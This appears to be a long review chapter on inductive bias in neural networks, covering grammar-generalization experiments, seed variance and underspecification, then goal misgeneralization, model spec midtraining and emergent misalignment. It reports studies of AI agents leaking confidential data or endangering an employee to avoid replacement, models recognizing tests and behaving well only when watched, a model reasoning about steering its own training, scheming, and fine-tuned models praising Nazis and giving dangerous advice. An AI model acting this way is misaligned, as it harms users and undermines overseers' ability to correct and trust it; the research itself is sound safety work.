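Adding a thousand ambiguous examples would not change the first row, but adding two deciding examples reverses the preference. A network that always chooses the linear rule may therefore have a bias that a few deciding examples would overcome. Inoculation, which Warstadt and colleagues used with MSGS, tests for this by adding deciding examples until the model's choice changes. The number needed also depends on the error rate the learner assumes. A learner that assumed errors in 30% of examples would multiply the odds by only 2.3 per deciding example, and would need six instead of two.

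### Why a trained network is not an ideal learner

The learner in the table considers only two rules, but a network can also memorize the two deciding examples as exceptions and follow the linear rule everywhere else. The share of deciding examples also matters, because networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error on a small batch of examples. Two deciding examples among 10,000 hardly affect that average, whereas under Bayes' rule the other 9,998 don't reduce their effect.

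Trained networks may still roughly resemble Bayesian learners. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of the same network from different random parameters and counted how often each set of answers to the test items appeared. They compared these counts with estimates of the Bayesian probabilities, which are how often each set would appear if one drew parameters at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. The two agreed closely on tasks such as classifying handwritten digits and film reviews. Batch size and the choice of optimizer (the variant of SGD) made smaller differences.

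If this also held for the question task, the share of runs that chose the hierarchical rule would be an estimate of the prior odds. But the study used two-way classification, with test items from the same datasets as the training items, so it did not test cases where two rules conflict. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) argues from an exact solution that the parameters SGD settles on are distributed quite differently from the Bayesian posterior. Both results can be true because Mingard and colleagues compared only the models' answers, and many parameter settings give the same answers.

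### How much a set of seeds can show

Suppose 14 of 20 runs choose the hierarchical rule. The observed share is p = 0.7. With n runs and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval for the true share is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from about 48% to 85%. In odds, that is from slightly below even to almost 6 to 1, so the learner may have no preference at all. If 56 of 80 runs chose the hierarchical rule, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 79%. Three runs out of three give an interval from 44% to 100%. The number of test sentences doesn't appear in the formula. Testing a network on 10,000 sentences measures that network precisely, but it is still one network.

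Counting runs makes sense only if each run settles on a rule. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 seeds per setting on the question task. With a data mixture that mostly favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the generalization set, so individual networks were inconsistent. Most six-layer networks reached 100% but some ended at 0%, so an average of 70% could come either from inconsistent networks or from a mix of networks at these two extremes.

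Seeds also matter when the training data are natural text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must classify whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the final classifier. On ordinary test pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the runs on pairs where guessing would score 50% and a shortcut, such as assuming that sentences with the same words imply each other, gives the wrong answer.

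| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 0% | 35% | 12% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

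All the runs failed on the passive sentences in the last row, so that failure comes from the set-up rather than the seed. In the second row, the outcome depended heavily on the seed. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that BERT's bias is too weak to select the same one each time. If so, a wide spread across seeds is evidence of a weak bias. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the better and worse ones lie in separate basins, or regions of low error with higher error between them. This suggests that the two groups learned distinct solutions rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same one.

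The 100 runs described above all started from the same pretrained model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. Scores on ordinary MNLI pairs again fell within one percentage point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. Their rank correlation with scores on the shortcut test was only 0.07, so choosing the run with the best ordinary score would hardly help find one that avoided the shortcuts. The five pretrained models also differed systematically from one another.

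The pretraining seed can matter even more than the fine-tuning seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that differ only in their pretraining seeds. The models reached similar pretraining losses but generalized very differently after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of them with 14 seeds each, those that had generalized well or badly mostly did so again, and only borderline models varied much. BERT may be borderline on McCoy and colleagues' test, which would explain the wide spread in its results, but this is a guess.

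Twenty fine-tuning runs of one public model all start from the same pretrained weights, so they count as only one sample for a claim about that kind of pretraining, though they are twenty samples for a claim about that model. This limits most of the evidence from BERT, RoBERTa-base and T5.

### What equal test scores leave undecided

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. These models may behave very differently on other data. One of the paper's examples is a standard epidemic model in which early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Growth of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2, so early case counts don't determine which pair is right. At the epidemic's peak, about 30%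 of the population is infected at once under the first pair, and about 5% under the second.

Underspecification, where the training data fit more than one rule equally well, differs from a conflict in the data, where a shortcut predicts the training answers better than the intended rule does. Such a conflict should produce the same fault in every run. Poverty-of-the-stimulus experiments are underspecified because neither rule fits the training data better, so a preference that recurs across seeds is evidence of bias.

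For language models, the mathematics of the loss explains why ordinary testing misses such differences. If p(x) is the true probability of a text x and q(x) is the probability the model gives it, the expected loss is

−Σ p(x) log q(x).

A text that never occurs has p(x) = 0, so it contributes nothing to the expected loss, however the model handles it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with strings like "aabb" and "aaabbb", which follow two rules: the numbers of "a"s and "b"s are equal, and no "a" follows a "b". A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still obey the first by adding "bb".

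Transformers trained only on correct strings completed such prompts with equal numbers 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. Reizinger and colleagues then trained other models with an additional objective that either encouraged or discouraged equal numbers after these prompts. All the models reached the same minimal test loss but differed greatly in how often they followed the rule. The test loss therefore cannot explain the 43.7%, which they attribute to inductive bias. The experiment doesn't show which part of the set-up the bias came from.

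Real text rarely excludes a sentence completely, but very rare sentences cause nearly the same problem. Suppose one text in a million contains a deciding sentence, and one model gives those texts a probability 150 times lower than another model does. The average loss per text differs by ln(150) / 1,000,000, or about 0.000005, which is too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result, that a model can match the training distribution almost perfectly and still lack the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

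They also point out that two models can give identical probabilities to every text and still have different parameters, so the same fine-tuning may change them differently. Testing the pretrained models' outputs, however thoroughly, would not reveal this difference.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds diverged during training and later converged again. Larger models converged faster, and the smallest never did. But models that agree closely on average can still disagree on the rare sentences that distinguish two rules.

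### Why "simpler" needs a definition

Researchers often attribute the rule a network learns to a bias toward simplicity. They can measure a rule's simplicity by the length of the description it needs, but that length depends on the description language. The hierarchical question rule takes one line in a language with a command for finding the main clause, but in a language that can only count words, it first requires a whole parser, which makes it much longer than the linear rule. McCoy and colleagues' tree network is closer to the first language, and an ordinary recurrent network is closer to the second.

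Translating a description from one general-purpose language to another changes its length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than the difference in length between the two rules. Appealing to simplicity therefore explains little unless the researcher specifies how the rules are represented without using the outcome, as Ahuja and colleagues did when they wrote out the competing grammars.

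Experiments have changed which solutions a network favours without changing the data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that transformers tend to generate simple, compressible sequences, and that how strongly they do so depends on the activation function, a small formula applied inside each layer. The common ReLU function gave the strongest bias towards simplicity, while sine and tanh produced more complex sequences.

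Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, including Tian Qin, found a less orderly pattern in their study of attention, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fit both a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which also requires the brackets to pair up properly. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule.

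Weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, is supposed to encourage simple solutions. It made networks with one or three layers more likely to follow the counting rule, but networks with two layers more likely to follow the nesting rule. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, then which rule is simpler depends on the number of layers.

The amount of data matters as well when one rule fits slightly better than the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner that minimizes

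length of the rule + N × average cost of its errors,

where N is the number of examples. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and its errors cost 0.1 bits per example, while a complex rule takes 600 bits and makes no errors. The learner prefers the simple rule up to 5,000 examples and the complex rule after that. In tests with images of digits, networks switched between features such as colour and shape much as this account predicted. A bias measured at one dataset size may therefore not hold at another.

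More data can strengthen a bias when every example is ambiguous. In a neural network, a rule corresponds to a region of possible parameters. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a formula for the Bayesian posterior probability of such a region. If two solutions fit equally well, the formula implies that the odds for the simpler one grow in proportion to Nᵏ, where N is the number of examples and k is how much the solutions differ on a measure of complexity. With k = 1, ten times as much ambiguous data makes the odds ten times higher. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favours.

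A bias depends on the whole training set-up. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) lists the architecture, optimizer, objective and regularizers (settings such as weight decay) as its sources. For a pretrained model, the pretraining data and seed are also sources. A claim such as "transformers prefer linear rules" is justified only if the result holds when the factors other than architecture vary, and it did not hold on the question task.

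### What looking inside a model can add

In the 2018 experiments, small classifiers called probes could identify the main auxiliary even in networks that fronted the first auxiliary. A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers remove or change the feature and check whether the model's answers change.

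Li and colleagues show why these methods can disagree. Some of their bracket networks had attention heads that distinguished positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones, which is the information the nesting rule needs. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the generalization set. The researchers then made every head spread its attention evenly. Afterward, networks whose heads had always attended to those positions followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. But networks with another type of head, which had switched its focus depending on how the string ended, followed the rule more often.

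On ordinary strings, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on the generalization set. Testing only on ordinary data can therefore miss a mechanism that matters when the rules conflict. On the question task, heads that focused on the main auxiliary also predicted the hierarchical rule, but disabling them barely changed the networks' choices.

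Internal evidence, such as an attention pattern, is useful for predicting which rule a model will follow if researchers have many comparable models whose behaviour they already know. Li and colleagues had 270 networks trained on brackets and 79 trained on questions. Someone with a single large model can't test across models whether an attention pattern predicts the rule.

In their bracket experiment, some one-layer networks also followed an unplanned third rule, accepting any generalization string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones. Generalization strings may begin with either bracket, so such a network gets an intermediate score, as if it had no clear bias toward either counting or nesting.

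### A checklist for reading a published result

- Could the learner have met deciding examples anywhere, including in pretraining, in another task or in the data used to choose settings?
- Did the network pass the ordinary test, and did a control show that it could learn either rule from clear evidence?
- Do the scores for the two rules add up to about 100%, and could a third rule give the same answers as one of them?
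- Would scoring the whole output instead of the first word change the conclusion?
- How many independent runs are there at the stage the claim is about, and does the paper show each run's score?
- Had the networks' choices on the generalization set stopped changing when training ended?
- If the paper calls one rule simpler, how did it measure simplicity, and would another reasonable measure reverse the order?
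- If the paper explains the choice by an internal mechanism, did the researchers intervene on it using sentences where the rules disagree?
- Does the claim cover only what the researchers varied?

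## Setting up the same test for values and goals

Examples of good behaviour can fit several different values, just as the question data fit more than one rule for choosing the auxiliary. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to say that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model might come to favour affordable things, or American things, or it might learn only the preference for cream cheese. To find out which, an experimenter can ask it about cars or paintings, where the affordable option and the American one may differ. The cheese conversations are the ambiguous training data, and the questions about cars and paintings are the generalization set.

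### Goals that training feedback cannot separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this ambiguity for agents, meaning systems that choose actions. A policy π specifies what an agent does in each situation. The agent trains under a set of conditions S, and its feedback follows an objective U. The environment is ambiguous between U and another goal V if both have the same best policies under every training condition σ:

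{π that maximize E[U]} = {π that maximize E[V]} for every σ in S,

where E[U] is the average score by U that a policy obtains under σ. The goals also have to come apart somewhere. V diverges substantially from U if, under some condition, every policy that is best for V falls far short of the best possible score on U. Such conditions correspond to the generalization set.

The grammar experiments required two rules to give the same answer to every training input, but a test of goals only requires two goals to have the same best policy. Suppose three actions score 10, 9 and 0 under goal U, and 10, 0 and 9 under goal V. The first action is best under both goals, so the environment is ambiguous even though U and V rank the other two actions differently. An agent that still makes mistakes during training can therefore receive feedback that fits U better than V.

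Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent scores as well as possible on U in training, then competently pursues some other goal under new conditions and scores very badly on U. The term doesn't cover an agent that stops working under the new conditions. It also excludes specification gaming, where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward, because in goal misgeneralization the training feedback is correct.

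Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn either to say whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two behaviors give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If some labels are wrong in a way the model can learn to predict, the data are no longer ambiguous, because predicting the engineer's labels then scores better than correctly judging the code.

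Friedl and colleagues also prove that if training could produce every agent that performs perfectly in an ambiguous environment, it could produce one that misgeneralizes. An agent that pursues V everywhere also acts optimally for U throughout training, so the feedback can't rule it out. The proof doesn't establish how likely this outcome is, which depends on the training procedure's inductive bias.

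### Game-playing agents from 2021 to 2023

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. Langosco and colleagues changed simple video games so that the reward coincided with something else during training.

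| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
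| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the last game, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, so collecting spare keys wastes time. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. They considered a third possible goal, moving towards the wall at the end of the level, but in further tests "move right" explained the behaviour better.

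In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found cases that nobody had designed. One agent earned rewards by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside an expert that always did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than of goals.

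Goal misgeneralization doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, such as "j + o − 6", in which the model asks for both values before answering. When they asked it to evaluate "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" Its behaviour fit the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

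A preference for colour over shape does not fully explain why agents chose the yellow gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that shrinking the agent's image had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. Among 100 agents that differed only in random seed, most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

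Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the agent's input, which represents the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that relies on the red grid has trouble seeing a green line and goes to the gem instead. When the agents were tested with one red line and one green line on a black background, roughly half preferred each. The agents' preferences between those lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and a red line. The apparent choice between colour and shape was largely an arbitrary choice of grid, which varied with the seed.

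Some seeds produced very unusual agents. Of 512 agents that learned to find a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experiment with 20 seeds would have about a 4% chance of including an agent that rare.

### Model spec midtraining

Some language model developers write a document describing how a model should behave, often called a model spec or constitution, and fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suspected that this can fail in new situations because the conversations fit too many explanations of the behavior they show. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on varied synthetic documents about the spec and the reasons for it.

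The cheese example comes from the main demonstration, which used two specs, one that based the cheese preferences on affordability and one that based them on support for America. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-America spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four seeds.

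Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the cheese conversations seem to have strengthened the values even though neither value appeared in them. However, the two values had separate sets of test questions, so a model could score highly on both. A stricter test would make the model choose between an affordable foreign product and an expensive American one.

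The second experiment used a more realistic safety test. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. It was fine-tuned only on short conversations in which it gave a single reply. The spec discussed how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

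The comparison method fine-tuned models on conversations that include written reasoning, and was based on part of an earlier method, deliberative alignment. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Model | Original model | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Midtraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

These improvements are large, but they are weaker evidence about ambiguous data than the cheese results. The documents dealt directly with self-preservation, so the experiment tests whether a principle carries over from text and short conversations to an agent's actions. It doesn't compare two values that fit the same fine-tuning examples.

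Li and colleagues used the same test to compare specs that shared five core rules. One spec added the reasons for each rule, and another added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but reasons were better at stopping models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with detailed rules.

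Li and colleagues call the cheese experiment a toy demonstration and warn that midtraining may add little when a developer does a lot of reasoning training. As they increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations, Qwen3's harmful actions fell to almost none with or without midtraining, and the test became too easy to show any remaining difference. They ran this comparison with one seed.

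### How easily other training overrides it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They point out that documents praising American cream cheese might make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese conversations. The claim that midtraining changes how a model interprets fine-tuning requires the two stages to have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. If T is the strength of a value, M means midtraining and F means fine-tuning, the extra effect is

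T(M and F) − T(F only) − T(M only) + T(neither).

| Model | Extra effect on affordability | Extra effect on support for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Seven of the twelve effects are reliably above zero, though one only marginally. Llama, the model family Li and colleagues used, shows the effect for America but not for affordability. Each result comes from one seed, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

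Baines and colleagues also designed a new test, set in a fictional world so that associations from pretraining would matter less. The model assigns crews to trading voyages, and its goal could be either to follow a charter, whose rules never mention cost, or to choose the cheapest crew. In ambiguous fine-tuning examples, the crew that fits the charter is also the cheapest. The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

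| Goal in the midtraining documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that follow that goal |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

In this case, 2% was 164 examples out of 8,192. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining is brittle. This is right as a warning to developers, since large training sets are bound to contain some mistakes. But the reversal isn't irrational, because all 164 deciding examples pointed the same way and an ideal Bayesian learner would probably have switched too.

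In ordinary conversation, the model that now chose the cheapest crew still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model whose choices followed it. Asking a model about its values can therefore mislead us about what it will do.

Midtraining also helped less with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air followed those clauses 53% of the time with midtraining and 19% without it. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without giving worked examples.

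The safety results for the Qwen models replicated better. Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released and found similar rates of harmful actions. They then replaced some fine-tuning examples with ones that violated the spec. When they replaced 2% of the examples, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time with midtraining and 65% without it. When they replaced 20%, the midtrained model's rate returned to 67%, the same as the original model's. Li and colleagues had reported that the rate changed less as violating examples were added. But their curve started at about 50% with no violating examples, which conflicts with the 5% they give for the same condition elsewhere.

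Other developers have had mixed results with related methods. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes midtraining a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AI systems behave well or badly. The effects mostly disappeared after reasoning training, and the two kinds of scenario produced no overall difference on tests of agents. The documents did not explain a spec, so the result is only indirect evidence about Li and colleagues' method. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports more success with Gemini 3 Flash and credits the fine-tuning conversations with making the traits carry over to new settings.

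### How a value differs from a rule of grammar

Values vary in strength, unlike the choice between two auxiliaries at the start of a question. Suppose a dispatcher chooses the charter's crew whenever doing so costs less than w extra coins. If that crew is also the cheapest in every training example, the examples fit any w from zero upwards, so the competing goals form a continuous range. A test at a single extra cost shows only whether w is above or below that amount.

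Baines and colleagues therefore varied the extra cost of choosing the charter's crew. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model with charter midtraining kept choosing that crew as the cost rose. After fine-tuning with 2% profit examples (164 in total), it chose that crew much less often at higher prices. These examples weakened the charter's influence on the model's choices but did not eliminate it.

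One of Shah and colleagues' games shows a mixed goal more directly. An agent earns points for collecting apples and loses them when monsters catch it, but it can collect shields for protection. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so it would have done well either by always preferring shields or by preferring them only when monsters were around. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, though not as single-mindedly as it could have. Its behaviour fell between the two goals, which an experimenter would have missed by forcing it into one category or the other.

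Reinforcement learning introduces a further difference because the model produces its own attempts instead of learning from answers the developer supplies. Training then strengthens whatever led to a rewarded outcome, regardless of the reason behind it. Baines and colleagues compared the two methods on the same ambiguous voyages, using a version of Google's Gemma 4. Charter midtraining raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. In the latter case, the model usually chose the cheapest crew.

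When the model could reason in writing before choosing, it often used the charter to narrow down the options but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It sometimes quoted charter phrases that appeared only in its midtraining data. Both methods used the same kind of ambiguous task, so the difference must come from the training method. Ahuja and colleagues likewise found that small transformers learned different grammatical rules from the same sentences when the training objective changed.

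An agent's actions can also change the data it learns from. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster was always better, so its experience fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Its experience distinguished the two goals only after it had become skilled and cut down nearly every tree. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back.

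A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. It also lists the awareness as an uncontrolled factor in its midtraining study, since the documents might have made the models better at noticing tests rather than better behaved. An experimenter can look for signs of awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but such checks may become less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that tests of unreleased models indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

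A third possible rule is to behave well only when a test seems likely. It agrees with the intended rule on every test item, so a model that follows it gets the same score as a model that always behaves well. In a post on goal misgeneralization, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe an extreme version, a system that pursues an unwanted goal but knows that its developers would penalize it for showing this. In training, it would behave exactly like the intended system. With the letter strings, an experimenter could separate such rules by adding strings like "abbba". Here, the experimenter needs a situation that the model does not take for a test, which gets harder to construct as models get better at recognizing tests.

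Some models also reason about their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. They found this while reading transcripts of standard tests for Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The tests didn't mention training. In the examples they found, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect other goals. Their best guess is that the habit came from reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning.

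This would undermine the experiment earlier than test recognition does. The method assumes that the experimenter controls the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses its actions for their effect on its future behaviour has partial control of that data. Its final values may therefore reflect its initial values more than any preference between two goals that fit the feedback. This is less of a problem in ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers, because the model's own output is not part of the data.

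### Whether "inductive bias" is the right term

In *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, Daniel Tan proposes measuring such preferences systematically. Tan asks which policy a language model tends to learn by default when several achieve a similar training loss, and calls this tendency a generalization propensity. Each measurement would pair a narrow set of training data with a test for a broader trait. Tan's usual example is fine-tuning on narrow harmful data and then testing for wider misbehaviour. Many such pairs would give something like a personality profile of a model. Researchers could then check how the profile changes when they filter the pretraining data or train the model to have a particular character.

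Tan hopes this will help with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Scheming is hard to remove with feedback on behaviour because a successful schemer behaves well during training. It would be safer if models tended to learn honest cooperation in the first place.

A commenter on the post doubted that research on inductive bias would help much here, because the term usually refers to something much lower-level than scheming. The commenter asked whether Tan meant it as a metaphor or believed that low-level biases could explain a property such as "alignment with developer intent". Tan largely agreed with the objection and gave it as the reason for avoiding the term, but added that an account of high-level tendencies should still be consistent with what researchers know about simpler cases.

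A preference for scheming over cooperation, when the training data fit both, is an inductive bias by definition, but calling it a bias doesn't explain it. We can learn almost nothing about whether a model will scheme from findings such as how weight decay affects models trained on bracket strings.

Lovering and colleagues' finding from the grammar experiments, that models favour features they can extract easily, may also apply to values. Tan similarly suggests that a model learns a policy more easily if it already has much of the internal machinery for it. An experimenter could test this by measuring how quickly a model learns each of two values from clear examples, then fine-tuning fresh copies on ambiguous examples to see whether they adopt the value that was quicker to learn. This would work for affordability and support for America, but would be much harder for scheming because the experimenter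 would need a reliable way to tell when a model had learned it.

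## What models infer from narrow fine-tuning data

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Their study works as a poverty-of-the-stimulus experiment because the training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be harmful", and the model's answers on other topics show which it learned.

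### How ambiguous the insecure code was

The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that had security holes, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper that reproduced the result. The main test of generalization was eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and a second model graded the answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reused this test, sampling 100 answers to each question and counting those that scored below 50 out of 100 for alignment.

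Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to open questions 20% of the time, or 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. A control model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no broad misalignment, so practice at coding was not the cause. The 20% rate fits neither a model that had learned only to write insecure code, which would score close to zero on the open questions, nor one that had learned to be harmful everywhere, which would score close to 100%.

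A malicious assistant could harm a programmer in many ways, but all these answers contain the same kind of fault. By the size principle, such uniform data should favour the narrow rule. GPT-4o had also learned earlier to answer ordinary questions helpfully, which is evidence against a rule of being harmful everywhere. If the model still moves towards the broad rule, either its preference for that rule must be fairly strong, or the rule must be more specific than "be harmful", perhaps "harm the user without being noticed".

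Fine-tuning on bad advice also causes misalignment. The OpenAI researchers generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones.

Another dataset is harder to explain because its answers are harmless. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos". These models also became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malice in the unpopular answers. A third rule, "don't behave like the usual assistant", would fit the odd tastes, the insecure code and the bad advice. A test that scores only harm can't tell these explanations apart, because a model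 that learned this rule would also give some harmful answers.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and compares each model with controls trained on matched harmless data. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment differed markedly in which behaviours had changed. A single rate can also make a loss of ability look like a change in conduct.

The effect also depends on small details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of that recovery came from a difference in answer length. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wen and colleagues found that the same data could make one checkpoint misaligned and a neighbouring one slightly safer.

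### The same code, written for a class

In their most informative control, Betley and co-authors kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. A helpful assistant would have given the same answers to these requests, so the answers no longer suggested malice. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

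The requests may have made this difference by leading the model to attribute the code to helpfulness rather than malice, as Betley and co-authors proposed. Alternatively, the model may have learned to behave badly only when a prompt mentions teaching.

A model that had learned only to do what the user asks should write secure code when nobody requests a security hole. But Tan and colleagues found that the models trained on classroom requests wrote insecure code without such a request about as often as models trained on the original dataset. They apparently did not become broadly misaligned, however.

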